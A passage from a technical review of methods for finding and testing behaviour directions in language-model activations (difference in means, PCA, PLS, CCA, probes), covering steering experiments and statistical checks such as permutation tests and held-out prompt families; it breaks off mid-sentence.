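The cosine of 0.99 in the first row is close to the exact match that the algebra predicts for unpenalised least squares, even though penalised logistic regression could have departed from it. The cosines in the second row are low, so the choice between a pattern and a filter matters a great deal when interpreting the vector or adding it to activations. The probe weights, which a researcher might call "the recovering direction", are more than 70° away from the average difference between the two groups.

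The last two rows come from training each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and comparing the two least similar versions. Any two of these training sets share three quarters of their questions, which makes the vectors look more stable than they are. Even if a vector were just the average of noise over the training questions, two versions would have a cosine of about 0.75.

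A rough correction treats the error in each vector as an average over its questions. The difference in means would then have a cosine of about 0.96 between entirely separate question sets of the same size, while the probe weights would have a cosine of only about 0.28 in Llama and 0.36 in Qwen. These estimates are probably somewhat low, because they start from the least similar pair, but they still suggest a much larger gap in stability than the figures of 0.99 and 0.82 do.

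This instability is unsurprising given how little data there was. For the multistep arithmetic task, Llama produced about 35,500 activations, of which 11% were recovering. After the researchers balanced the two groups and left out a fifth of the questions, about 6,200 activations remained for 4,096 dimensions, or 1.5 per dimension. Activations from the same solution also resemble one another, so the effective number is smaller. In the invented case with equal noise, CCA did far worse than the difference in means at similar ratios of activations to dimensions.

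However, a stable direction can still be a poor predictor. The first principal component of a large unlabelled dataset would be almost perfectly stable and might have nothing to do with recovering the answer. The AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.80 are for the probes, and we can't tell from the cosines how well the difference in means would work as a detector. Even when the cosine between pattern and filter is low, the pattern may detect the label well or badly. The cosine was 0.45 in Haufe and colleagues' two-channel example, where the pattern did nearly as well as the filter, and 0.32 in the invented case with variances of 100 and 1, where the pattern did far worse.

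A probe with unstable weights can still be a good detector. Two probes can weight thousands of dimensions differently and still rank new examples in nearly the same order, because many of the differences lie in directions where the activations barely vary. Although the individual weights of Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes are unreliable, the probes' accuracy on new questions is good evidence that the activations contain the information.

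### Missing comparisons

None of these studies explicitly uses CCA to relate activations to behaviour. Regressions and probes can handle a single behaviour score, and CCA differs from them only when there are several, for example if a researcher rates each response for refusal, politeness and confidence. No study here tests whether applying CCA to all the scores together finds better directions than a separate regression for each score.

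The comparisons are also incomplete. Heinzerling and Inui compared PLS with PCA but not with ridge regression, and Wu and colleagues compared the difference in means with a probe at only one sample size, 144 texts. A more useful experiment would apply one-component PLS, PLS with more components, ridge CCA, and PCA followed by regression to the same activations, with the number of labels ranging from 50 to 10,000. This would take little computation, because a researcher could store the activations once and reuse them for every method.

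Most of the models are small, with between 1 and 13 billion parameters, and the largest is Llama 3.3 70B. All have openly available weights, because outside researchers cannot read the activations of closed models. Even Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used two models from 2024, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

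## Steering experiments: which directions change behaviour

A direction that predicts a behaviour well may still have little effect when a researcher adds it to the activations. The effect of steering depends on how the model's later layers respond to the whole changed activation, including any changes unrelated to the behaviour, whereas prediction depends only on how examples project onto the direction.

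In the earlier example, one activation dimension carries the behaviour plus the topic and a second carries only the topic, so the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). Adding the filter to an activation raises the first dimension by 1 and lowers the second by 1, which is the same change as raising the behaviour by 2 and lowering the topic by 1. Steering with the filter therefore changes the topic, even though the filter ignores the topic when used as a detector. Adding the pattern raises the behaviour by 1 and leaves the topic unchanged.

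Of all the shifts v that raise a filter's output wᵀv by a given amount, the shortest points along the filter w and the least unusual points along the pattern Σw. The least unusual shift is the one that minimises vᵀΣ⁻¹v, its squared length after whitening. If steering disrupts a model's text by making its activations unusual, PLS patterns should steer better than CCA filters. This assumes that the later layers respond to the same filter that the researcher found, which only experiments can check.

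### Seven behaviours in one chat model

Im and Li compared four kinds of steering vector in a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters. Each training pair was a multiple-choice question followed once by the answer showing the behaviour and once by the opposite answer. They read the activations from layer 13, added each vector there, and chose its multiplier on separate questions. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which the model chose the answer showing the behaviour, first with the vector added and then with it subtracted.

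| Behaviour | Difference in means | PCA on differences | PCA on activations | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 74 / 10 | 48 / 18 | 48 / 34 | 52 / 14 |
| Corrigibility | 90 / 16 | 68 / 48 | 62 / 62 | 82 / 34 |
| One-boxing in Newcomb's problem | 64 / 24 | 48 / 40 | 50 / 40 | 50 / 28 |
| Refusal | 90 / 20 | 64 / 64 | 66 / 64 | 80 / 48 |
| Self-awareness | 80 / 12 | 32 / 36 | 32 / 36 | 36 / 16 |
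| Survival instinct | 64 / 18 | 58 / 30 | 58 / 28 | 44 / 26 |
| Wealth-seeking | 62 / 28 | 56 / 48 | 56 / 48 | 54 / 30 |

The difference in means had the largest effect in both directions on every behaviour. The average gap between adding and subtracting it was 57 percentage points, compared with 29 for the classifier, 13 for PCA on differences and 9 for PCA on activations. For refusal, the model gave almost the same answers whether the researchers added or subtracted a PCA vector.

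However, the vectors differed in length as well as direction. The PCA vectors had length one and the largest multiplier was 3, so PCA could never shift an activation by more than 3 units. The difference in means was not rescaled. Im and Li point out that the classifier's direction for corrigibility was similar to the difference in means but much shorter, which reduced its effect. A PCA vector that has no effect with either a positive or a negative multiplier may therefore have the wrong direction or just be too short.

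Their optimality theorem does not settle the matter either, because the squared distance it minimises weights errors equally in every direction. Apart from a constant, that distance is ‖v − μ‖², where μ is the mean difference. Suppose μ is (1, 0) and only the first dimension affects the behaviour. The vector (0, 0) leaves the behaviour unchanged, while (1, 1) produces the full change plus an irrelevant shift, but both are at distance 1 from μ and so count as equally bad.

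The theorem also covers only negative examples, but a steered model receives all kinds of prompts. On questions where the unsteered model already preferred the desired answer, adding the difference in means lowered that answer's average probability by 7 to 53 percentage points across all seven behaviours. Using the classifier instead raised it by 1 to 12 points across all seven. The 44-point drop for corrigibility is hard to reconcile with 90% accuracy overall, so this test may have used different multipliers.

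The ranking was less clear when the model wrote free-form answers, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10. The difference in means had the largest effect on four behaviours and the classifier on three, while neither PCA method had the largest effect on any. For corrigibility, the gap in ratings between adding and subtracting the vector was 7.6 points with the classifier and 2.3 with the difference in means.

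### Good detectors that steer badly, and the reverse

Wu and colleagues tested steering on the same 500 concepts they had used for detection. For each concept, the two Gemma models answered ten ordinary instructions while the researchers added the concept's direction to the activations. Another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a response that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. The researchers tried 14 strengths, picked the one that scored best on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five.

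The difference in means scored 0.239, PCA on randomly paired differences 0.127, ordinary PCA 0.105 and the linear probe 0.098. The probe had matched the difference in means as a detector, but it steered slightly worse than ordinary PCA. All four scores are low compared with 0.894 for asking for the concept in the prompt and 0.543 for a direction trained for both detection and steering.

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, found much smaller differences between directions. They steered three Llama models and one Qwen model, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on 11 tasks such as refusing toxic requests, reasoning step by step and translating. They computed a direction at every layer from at most 200 labelled prompts, scaled it to length one, and added it at every layer and token. In one condition the strength was fixed for the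 whole task, and in the other it was a linear function of the current activation, which they trained on ten example responses. The table gives the average accuracy over tasks and models.

| Direction | Fixed strength | Strength set by context |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 67% | 76% |
| Logistic regression | 68% | 76% |
| Recursive feature machine, a nonlinear predictor | 66% | 79% |
| Random | 29% | 62% |

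At a fixed strength, the three learned directions were within two points of one another. Letting the strength vary improved each by at least 8 points, so researchers who want better control may gain more from adjusting the strength than from replacing the difference in means.

The two studies also disagree about probes, probably because they trained them on different amounts of data. Hsu and colleagues used one activation per prompt, so in most of their models they had far fewer examples than dimensions. A classifier's weights then tend to stay fairly close to the difference in means, as the smallest-norm CCA solution did in the invented case. Wu and colleagues trained their probe on every token of 144 texts, which gave it many more examples and let its weights move further towards a filter.

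A random direction had little effect at a fixed strength, but it reached 62% when its strength was trained to depend on the context. This is close to the 67% that the difference in means reached at a fixed strength. The trained strength can supply much of the information about when to intervene, even if the direction has no particular relation to the task. Successful steering with a strength that depends on the context is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents the behaviour.

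Hsu and colleagues also found directions that steered well but detected poorly. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights, steered better than fixed-strength directions in all four models. But when they used LoRA's directions as detectors, accuracy averaged across layers was only 70% to 74%, compared with 66% to 68% for random directions and 93% to 97% for the recursive feature machine.

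### Where PCA kept up with the difference in means

PCA did much better in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026). They steered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on four benchmarks: truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA, 50 AxBench concepts, the Big Five personality traits and basic emotions. Every method's vectors had the same range of lengths, from zero to the length of the activation itself, so PCA did not have the disadvantage it may have had in Im and Li's experiments.

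The table gives results for Gemma on all four benchmarks and for Qwen on two. AxBench scores run from 0 to 2 and the others from 0 to 100. The last row shows the researchers' own method, contrastive covariance steering (CCS).

| Method | Gemma: TruthfulQA | Gemma: AxBench | Gemma: personality | Gemma: emotion | Qwen: personality | Qwen: emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 | 67.7 | 19.7 |
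| Prompting | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 | 85.8 | 66.3 |
| Difference in means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 | 77.2 | 61.9 |
| PCA on differences | 79.9 | 0.44 | 75.8 | 78.4 | 71.8 | 60.7 |
| PCA on the target class | 85.7 | 0.53 | 72.7 | 77.5 | 81.2 | 63.1 |
| SEA | 79.7 | 0.24 | 61.7 | 24.8 | 68.3 | 20.9 |
| CCS | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 86.3 | 80.1 |

PCA on differences was still worse than the difference in means in every column, but often only slightly. PCA on the target class beat the difference in means in four of the six columns, and also on AxBench with Qwen and on personality and emotion with Llama.

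Centring may explain why PCA on differences came so much closer here. Xenos and colleagues subtract the mean of the reference class from each target activation, then take the first singular vector without centring again, so the shift between the classes counts towards the variance. Im and Li remove that shift by centring. Neither study ran both versions on the same data, so this explanation is an inference, and the difference in vector lengths could also explain part of the gap.

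PCA on the target class subtracts that class's own mean, so centring cannot explain its success. The method uses up to 32 components, with the number chosen separately for each concept. A steering vector is a single direction, so the components must be combined somehow. If the researchers projected the difference between class means onto the components, as CCS does with its own subspace, then PCA only filtered the mean shift. That would be quite different from steering with the first principal component, where PCA supplies the direction.

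PCA's good scores also did not carry over to long conversations. The researchers steered Qwen towards five AxBench concepts for 20 turns and measured the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept. With PCA on the target class, the share fell from 9% in the first turns to 4% in the last. All of these replies were fluent, but few were on the concept because the steering was so weak. With the difference in means, the share fell from 36% to 10%, mostly because the model began to repeat itself. With CCS, it fell from 93% to 80%.

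### A cross-covariance method that barely steers

Spectral editing of activations (SEA) is the method in this comparison that looks most like PLS-SVD. Qiu and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and two of them, Ziser and Cohen, had also developed SAL, which erases concepts using the cross-covariance matrix. SEA computes one cross-covariance matrix from positive examples and another from negative examples. It then decomposes both, keeps the directions that covary strongly with the positive examples, and discards those that covary strongly with the negative ones.

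SEA was among the weakest methods on most of the benchmarks. Averaged over the three models, SEA improved the unsteered score by 1% for personality and 6% for emotion, while the difference in means improved that score by 18% and 236%. In the long conversations, at least 98% of the replies steered with SEA were fluent, but at most 2% were on the concept.

These results are weak evidence against PLS, because SEA applies its directions differently. It projects each activation and mixes the projection with the original, whereas the difference in means adds the same vector to every token. A projection can only strengthen or weaken what is already in an activation, so it has little effect when the activation contains almost nothing related to anger. The mixing weight also cannot exceed 1, which limited how strongly the researchers could steer. A fairer test of PLS-SVD would add its directions to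 the activations at the same lengths as the other vectors.

With a yes/no label, one-component PLS gives the difference in means, so it has already had such a test. Heinzerling and Inui also changed the numbers in a model's answers by shifting activations along later PLS components, but they did not compare the results with PCA.

### When the steering vector is mostly topic

PLS finds whatever covaries with the label, whether or not it belongs to the behaviour. Suppose a topic shifts activations by a vector τ and appears in a share p₁ of the positive examples and p₀ of the negative ones. The difference in means then contains (p₁ − p₀)τ as well as the behaviour's shift. If p₁ is 90% and p₀ is 20%, this term is 0.7τ. If τ is also 2.3 times as long as the behaviour's shift and at right angles to it, the difference in means has a cosine of 0.85 with the topic and only 0.53 with the behaviour.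 More examples with the same proportions would make the estimate of this mixture more precise but would not remove the topic from it.

Xenos and colleagues produced this problem deliberately with ten AxBench concepts. They sorted instructions into five topic groups, then built two datasets of the same size: a balanced one with the natural mix of topics, and a skewed one in which about 90% of the examples came from one group. For each concept, they subtracted the grand mean (the average of all the class means) from the concept's mean activation. In the skewed data, the resulting vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so topic made up 72% of its squared length. Its steering score was 0.306, down 46% from 0.565 on the balanced data. CCS had a cosine of only 0.071 with the topic direction, and its score fell by 12%, to 0.543.

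CCA can avoid this problem when used as a detector. If the activations contain a clean signal of the behaviour, the CCA filter can use that signal and give the topic no weight, even when topic and label are correlated. If the signal is noisy, the filter will also use the topic, since it helps to predict the label. But converting the filter into a pattern gives the PLS direction again, which includes the topic.

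AxBench's training data contain an unintended confound. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write the positive texts and the Gemma model write the negative ones, so the difference in means for each concept includes the difference between the two models' writing styles. The positive examples for a concept also came from a single genre, while the negative examples mixed general text, code and mathematics.

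This may be why subtracting the grand mean helped so much on AxBench, where it steered better than the ordinary difference in means in all three models. If 50 of the 51 classes come from GPT-4o mini, the grand mean contains nearly the same writing style as the target class, so subtracting it leaves only about 2% of the style difference. This explanation is again an inference.

### Three ways to remove a confound

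The simplest solution is to use balanced prompts or matched pairs, which make p₁ − p₀ zero. But this works only for factors the researcher thinks of, and some of those can be hard to balance. For example, refusals may be shorter than other answers simply because they are refusals.

A researcher can instead project a known nuisance direction out of the steering vector. If δ is the steering vector and u is a unit vector along the topic direction, the corrected vector is δ − u(uᵀδ). In the test with skewed topics, this correction raised the score from 0.306 to 0.583, slightly above the 0.565 from balanced data. It requires topic labels and also removes any part of the behaviour that lies along u.

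CCS finds the nuisance directions from other concepts, so it needs labels for those concepts but not for topics. It first measures the scatter of each class c around the grand mean,

S_c = Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ,

where Σ_c is the covariance within the class and δ_c is the class mean minus the grand mean. For a target class t, it then subtracts the average scatter of the other classes:

A = S_t − r × average(S_c).

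The k leading eigenvectors of A are the directions along which the target class has the most scatter after this subtraction. CCS projects δ_t onto them and uses the result as the steering vector. When r is 0, the method is PCA on the target class around the grand mean. A larger r puts a larger penalty on directions along which the other classes also vary. Like CCA, CCS gives less weight to common variation, but it subtracts covariance instead of dividing by it. It therefore needs no matrix inversion and can run with fewer examples than dimensions.

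The weight r can matter a great deal. In the earlier case, the topic appears in 90% of the target examples. If it also appears in 20% of the examples of every other class, and so makes up about 20% of the grand mean, the target class has a scatter of 0.58‖τ‖² along the topic direction and each other class has 0.16‖τ‖². With r = 1, the topic direction has a large positive value, and the projection can easily keep it. The value becomes negative only when r exceeds about 3.6. In the experiments, choosing k and r separately for each concept improved AxBench scores by 0.14 to 0.19 over fixed values of k = 32 and r = 1.

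This tuning gives CCS an advantage over the difference in means, which has only its strength to tune. But even with the fixed values, CCS beat every other steering method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The projection also improved the ordinary difference in means on AxBench, by 0.28 to 0.36. In a blind study, 23 people rated 296 responses, and their ratings ranked five of the methods in the same order as the language model that judged the main experiments.

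CCS needs several other concepts for comparison. In a test on 20 AxBench concepts, adding 5 to 10 other concepts to the negative examples produced most of the improvement, and adding 50 did slightly worse than adding 20. Someone who has labels only for refusal would have to collect examples of other behaviours first. The subtraction could also remove part of the target if the other behaviours resemble it.

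### Choosing a principal component by its labels

In *Steering the Language Axis*, a single principal component steered Qwen 3.5-2B between English and Chinese better than the difference in means did. It was selected from 150 components for having the largest standardised difference between the two languages (Cohen's d). Both methods used shifts of similar size. Steering from English to Chinese succeeded in 24.5% of cases with the selected component and 11.2% with the difference in means. From Chinese to English, the rates were 47.5% and 25.2%.

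Cohen's d divides the difference in means by the standard deviation, so the hybrid method chooses components in a similar way to CCA. Suppose one component has a standard deviation of 10 and shifts by 5 between languages, and another has a standard deviation of 1 and shifts by 3. The difference in means, scaled to length one, puts a weight of 0.86 on the first and 0.51 on the second. Cohen's d is 0.5 for the first and 3 for the second, so the hybrid method uses only the second. If that component alone controls the output language, a hybrid vector moves it about twice as far as a difference-in-means vector of the same length.

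The method used 20,000 pairs of translated sentences, which match in meaning and are enough to estimate many components precisely. With 200 prompts, the estimates would be far noisier, and the best of 150 components could easily be one that did well by chance. The comparison with the difference in means covers only one small model and one pair of languages, but steering with the selected component worked in seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters.

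The effect depended on the vector's direction. Steering with the selected component at layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. But removing the component from early or middle layers barely changed the output language, so the model did not depend on it there.

Steering can also reduce accuracy, so researchers should measure more than the intended change. On 200 science questions, moderate steering made the model reason in Chinese in 98% of cases and lowered its accuracy from 92% to 80.5%. Under strong steering, the model always used Chinese but gave no valid answers.

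### Why some behaviours resist steering

Even the difference in means steers some behaviours well and others poorly. To find out why, Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested it on 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. He computed each vector from 250 pairs of answers at layer 13 and tested it on 500 other questions. He measured how much steering changed the model's preference for the answer showing the behaviour on each question, and counted the questions on which the preference moved the wrong way.

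Steering worked better when the differences within individual pairs pointed in similar directions. These differences had high cosines with their average for the six most steerable behaviours, but were widely scattered for the six least steerable, with some at right angles to the average. Steering also worked better when the positive and negative activations overlapped less along the line between their means. Braun measured this overlap on the same activations that defined the line, which makes every behaviour look better separated than it is but probably affects their ranking less.

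More data would not solve the problem. For most behaviours, a vector computed from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector computed from 500 pairs that included them. If the pairs are independent, a cosine of 0.9 implies that the 100-pair vector has a cosine of about 0.87 with the true mean difference, while a single pair's difference typically has a cosine of only about 0.18 with that mean. A researcher can therefore estimate the average shift accurately even when it is a poor description of the shift for individual prompts.

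Changing the training prompts did not solve the problem either. Braun tried seven formats, with or without instructions, worked examples or the answer itself. The resulting vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well overall, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one format tended to be hard with the others. He concludes that a single fixed vector is too simple for many behaviours. Hsu and colleagues' gains from varying the steering strength fit this view, since a strength that depends on the context can shrink or change sign on prompts where the usual shift would do harm.

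## Tests that separate a real direction from an overfitted one

A method that uses labels will return a direction even if the labels are random, and with few examples that direction can fit the training data perfectly. PCA doesn't use labels, so it can't overfit them, and its first component needs fewer checks than a PLS or CCA direction. PCA loses this advantage if the researcher uses labels to choose the component.

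### Two cases with random labels

Suppose a researcher has 200 activations with 4,096 equally noisy dimensions and assigns the labels by coin toss. Unregularised least squares fits these labels exactly. The table shows how strongly each method's projections typically correlate with the labels on the same 200 examples.

| Method | Correlation with random labels |
|---|---|
| First principal component | 0.06 |
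| Best of 150 principal components | 0.20 |
| Regression on 150 principal components | 0.87 |
| One-component PLS | 0.98 |
| Unregularised least squares | 1.00 |

None of these directions would predict the labels of new examples. In the second row, each component's correlation has a standard deviation of only about 0.07, but the researcher keeps the largest of 150. A correlation of 0.20 would have a p-value of about 0.005 if the researcher had examined only that component. The largest of 150 correlations is at least 0.20 by chance about half the time.

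PCA followed by selection is therefore a supervised method, though it overfits much less than the methods below it in the table. More labels reduce the overfitting. *Steering the Language Axis* also chose among 150 components, but it used 20,000 sentence pairs, so the largest correlation expected by chance would be only about 0.01.

The figure for PLS depends on the noise being equal in every direction. In general it is about 1/√(1 + n/P), where P is the participation ratio, the effective number of directions in which the activations vary. If P is 48, as in the earlier power-law example, the PLS correlation falls to 0.44 because PLS has fewer directions in which to fit noise, while the least squares correlation is still 1.00.

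### Holding out whole families of prompts

The basic check is to predict the scores of examples held out from fitting. With random labels, the held-out correlation is close to zero for every method in the table. But this check can fail when the held-out prompts closely resemble the training prompts.

Suppose 200 prompts come from 20 templates, ten from each, and a coin toss decides the label shared by all the prompts from a template. If each template shifts the activations in its own way, a direction can separate the labels using only these shifts. A random split puts prompts from nearly every template in both parts, so held-out accuracy could approach 100%. Holding out whole templates brings it back to about 50%.

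The right unit to hold out depends on the data. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) splits its examples by the word each question asks about, so none of these words appears in both training and test data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps both members of a matched pair in the same split, then tests its probes on datasets from other sources.

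Prompts from one family are not independent, so confidence intervals should also come from resampling whole families. For example, in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) resample each TruthfulQA question together with all its answers.

This check misses anything that accompanies the behaviour in every family, such as a topic or a writing style.

### Refitting every step

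Most analyses transform the activations before finding a direction. If any of these steps uses the held-out scores, the held-out test no longer works.

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki tested a form of supervised PCA that keeps the 10% of dimensions that correlate most strongly with the score and takes the first principal component of those. They shuffled the scores, so any relationship found was a false positive. When they repeated the selection inside each training fold, a standard permutation test gave false positives in about 5% of datasets, as intended. When they selected the dimensions once, using all the data, the same test gave them in 99.6% of datasets at one sample size and 92% at the other.

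Scaling and ordinary PCA do not use the scores, so fitting them to all the activations does far less harm, but refitting them in each training fold is still safer. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), a study of models trained on brain recordings, does this in one test, refitting a 200-component PCA, the scaling and the classifier each time it holds out a person. A researcher with plenty of unlabelled activations can instead fit the scaling and the PCA once on those.

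### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test measures how well the whole procedure does when the labels carry no information. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the labels, reruns every step that depends on them, and records the held-out score. The p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + B), where B is the number of shuffles and b is the number that scored at least as well as the real labels.

A permutation test has to refit the direction after each shuffle. Florian Braun's *Excess Separability* (2026) simulated tests for whether a model had seen benchmark questions in training. The intended false positive rate was 5%. Resampling the test items while keeping the fitted probe fixed gave rates of 3.0% to 8.7%, and permutation with refitting gave 2.0% to 2.5%.

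Refitting on shuffled labels is fast for ridge regression, which has a shortcut that logistic regression lacks. For a fixed penalty and fixed folds, the held-out predictions equal Πy, where y is the column of labels and the matrix Π depends only on the activations. The researcher computes Π once, and each shuffle then takes one matrix-vector product. Florian Braun estimates that 1,000 shuffles at 24 layers, with 2,000 items, take seconds on a laptop.

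Many studies shuffle the labels only a few times, which is enough when the gap between real and shuffled scores is large. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes to sort examples into three classes in 13 models. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 91% with real labels and averaged 33%, or chance, with shuffled ones. A smaller gap has to be judged against the full distribution of shuffled scores. In the brain-recording study, a classifier separated people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people with an AUROC of 0.86. With shuffled diagnoses, the AUROC averaged 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.11, so a real score of 0.70 would have been unremarkable.

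The shuffling should follow the structure of the data. That study shuffled diagnoses between people, not between recordings. Similarly, if every prompt in a template has the same label, the researcher should shuffle labels between templates. For matched pairs, the researcher should swap the two labels within randomly chosen pairs.

A permutation test does not detect a confound such as topic, because shuffling the labels breaks their link to topic as well as their link to behaviour. The test also doesn't account for uncertainty in anything the researcher holds fixed. Florian Braun subtracted an estimated baseline from his test statistic and got a p-value of 0.0075. When he allowed for the error in the baseline, the p-value rose to 0.0745.

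Later components need a different test from the permutation test. McIntosh found that permutation tests for PLS and CCA had false-positive rates of about 5% on unrelated tables at every sample size from 20 to 500. But in his simulation with 10,000 rows and two true associations, the tests also gave a false third association p-values of 0.001 for PLS and 0.004 for CCA. This third association did not reappear when he split the data in half. The tests probably failed because shuffling simulates data with no associations, which is the wrong comparison for a third component when the first two are real.

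### Searching over settings, layers and token positions

Ridge CCA needs a penalty, PLS needs a number of components, and all three methods need a layer and a token position. The number of combinations grows quickly. After a first search had picked five layers, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared three kinds of probe and three ways of combining tokens at each layer, for a total of 45 combinations. The best of 45 scores overestimates how well that combination will do on new data.

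Nested cross-validation corrects for the bias that comes from choosing settings and scoring them on the same data. The researcher sets aside an outer fold and divides the remaining data into inner folds. They use the inner folds to choose the penalty, layer and other settings, then score the resulting direction on the outer fold. Repeating this for each outer fold estimates how well the whole procedure performs. It does not validate any single direction, because each outer fold may lead to a different layer or penalty.

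The size of the bias varies greatly between studies. In *Character Information in Language Models*, choosing the layer on the test data would have raised accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019 per task. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found an average inflation of 0.034 and a maximum of 0.191. In 9 of its 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the model's output only because the researchers had chosen it on the test data.

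Picking the layer with the highest test correlation biases that correlation upwards, and the bias is larger when the test set is small. With random labels, a correlation computed on 40 test examples has a standard deviation of 0.16, so the best of 32 unrelated layers would reach about 0.33. With 2,000 test examples, it would reach only 0.05. The bias is smaller in real models because neighbouring layers resemble each other.

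A permutation test can account for the search over layers and positions if the researcher repeats the search on each set of shuffled labels. The researcher records the best score from each set and compares the best real score with these. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shows that choosing the best layer can raise the score even when the labels are shuffled. Its probes predicted whether a model would answer medical questions correctly. With shuffled labels, the AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer averaged about 0.56 and reached 0.62 in one case. The real labels gave 0.71 to 0.77, well above the scores from shuffled labels.

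*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, shuffled labels only at the layer it had already selected. The shuffles therefore leave out the search for that layer, and the paper rightly does not present the result as a full permutation test.

### Agreement between two halves

Held-out prediction tests whether projections onto a direction predict behaviour, but probes with very different weights can predict equally well. To test the direction itself, a researcher can fit it separately on two halves of the data and compute the cosine between the two fitted directions.

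For PLS with one score, the errors in the two halves are independent, so this cosine also gives an estimate of accuracy. If the halves have a cosine of s, the direction fitted to all the data has a cosine with the true direction of about

√(2s/(1 + s)).

In the invented case with 4,096 dimensions and class means 4 apart, splitting 200 examples into halves of 100 gives two directions with a cosine of 0.09. The formula gives 0.40, matching the earlier result. A direction can therefore be useful for detection even when the cosine between halves is low.

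The size of cosine that can arise by chance depends on how unevenly the activations vary. If the noise is equal in all 4,096 dimensions, directions fitted to random labels have cosines with a standard deviation of 0.016. The standard deviation is generally about 1/√P, where P is the participation ratio, a measure of how many dimensions the variance is spread across. Guda measured a participation ratio of 14 on open-ended prompts, which gives a standard deviation of 0.27, so a cosine of 0.3 would be weak evidence. Shuffling the labels in each half gives the right baseline for any dataset.

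The two halves of a split-half test should contain different families of examples. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) computed emotion directions in a speech model from recordings by ten speakers. When each half had different speakers, the two anger directions had a cosine of 0.65, but the cosine between anger and surprise was 0.60, so the direction was hardly specific to anger. Sadness was much more distinct: the cosine between its two directions was 0.58 higher than its cosine with the nearest other emotion. About a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from using the same speakers for both emotions.

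Agreement between directions does not show that they affect behaviour. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), vectors computed from different datasets in Qwen 3.5 9B had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, yet steering with them had no effect. In another case, a vector that aligned with none of the others still changed behaviour on a second dataset. A direction can also be stable because both halves of the data share a confound, or because PLS tends towards the first principal component, as Helmer and colleagues found.

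### Testing PLS components one at a time

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki's text-analysis method combines several of these checks. An earlier version regressed scores on the leading principal components of averaged word vectors. The later version uses PLS components instead and adds a test for each component.

The test splits the examples in half at random, fits one PLS component on the first half, and correlates its predictions with the scores in the second. It does this J times, usually 50, and converts each correlation r to z = arctanh(r), which is closer to normally distributed. The test statistic is

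t = z̄ / (S√(1/J + n₂/n₁)),

where z̄ and S are the mean and standard deviation of the z values, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the training and test halves. An ordinary t-test would omit n₂/n₁ and treat the splits as independent, although they reuse the same examples. With 50 equal splits, the extra term makes the standard error about seven times larger. Without it, the test gave false positives in about 40% of null datasets when the intended rate was 5%.

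The t-test is an approximation, recommended only with at least 25 examples and no principal component holding more than a third of the variance after standardisation. Many sets of activations will fail the second condition. The alternative is an exact permutation test that keeps the splits fixed and shuffles the scores. In simulations with a target false-positive rate of 5%, the t-test's actual rate was 3.5% to 5.4% where the conditions held, and the permutation test's was 4.2% to 5.7% across all simulations.

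The new t-test also detects more real relationships than the usual permutation test of cross-validated predictions. With 40 English words and a planted signal that explained 40% of the variance in the scores, the t-test detected the signal in 96.5% of datasets and the permutation test in 81.5%. With 500 words and a signal that explained 5%, the two tests detected it about equally often. The t-test was also more than 100 times faster. Most of this evidence comes from fixed word vectors, but one experiment used contextual vectors from XLM-R, a multilingual language model, averaged over sentences. In that experiment, the detection rates with 40 words were 96.5% for the t-test and 80% for the permutation test.

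After finding a significant component, the procedure removes it from the data and tests the next, stopping at the first that is not significant. The first component with no real relationship to what remains of the score must pass its test before the procedure can make any false claim. If each test is valid, the chance of making any false claim therefore stays at 5%. The proof covers a version with one split and normally distributed data, but not repeated splits. In simulations, the repeated-split version claimed more components than were planted in at most 6.8% of datasets, and the excess over 5% was within sampling error.

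With 13,365 English words rated for pleasantness, the single-split version kept all five components it tested, with held-out correlations of 0.74, 0.34, 0.21, 0.11 and 0.06. These need not be five separate causes, because in a simulation where only one direction determined the score, prediction still usually required six PLS components on real word vectors and two on independent Gaussian data.

The study does not report how accurately the original PCA pipeline predicted the same scores, so whether PLS was an improvement is unknown. It does compare PLS with supervised PCA and a ridge probe. With 40 words and added noise, the exact test detected the relationship in 46% of datasets using PLS, 43% using the ridge probe and 41% using supervised PCA. For infrared spectra with fat content as the score, where one principal component held 98.6% of the variance, the rates were 54% for PLS, 99.5% for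 the ridge probe and 63% for supervised PCA. This fits the earlier calculation that one dominant direction hurts PLS much more than ridge CCA.

The exact test assumes that the examples are independent, so prompts from shared templates would need splits and shuffles by template.

### An experiment close to a fair comparison

Sadeghi and Becker come closest to comparing PLS and ridge CCA fairly on activations. For labels of truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, they computed

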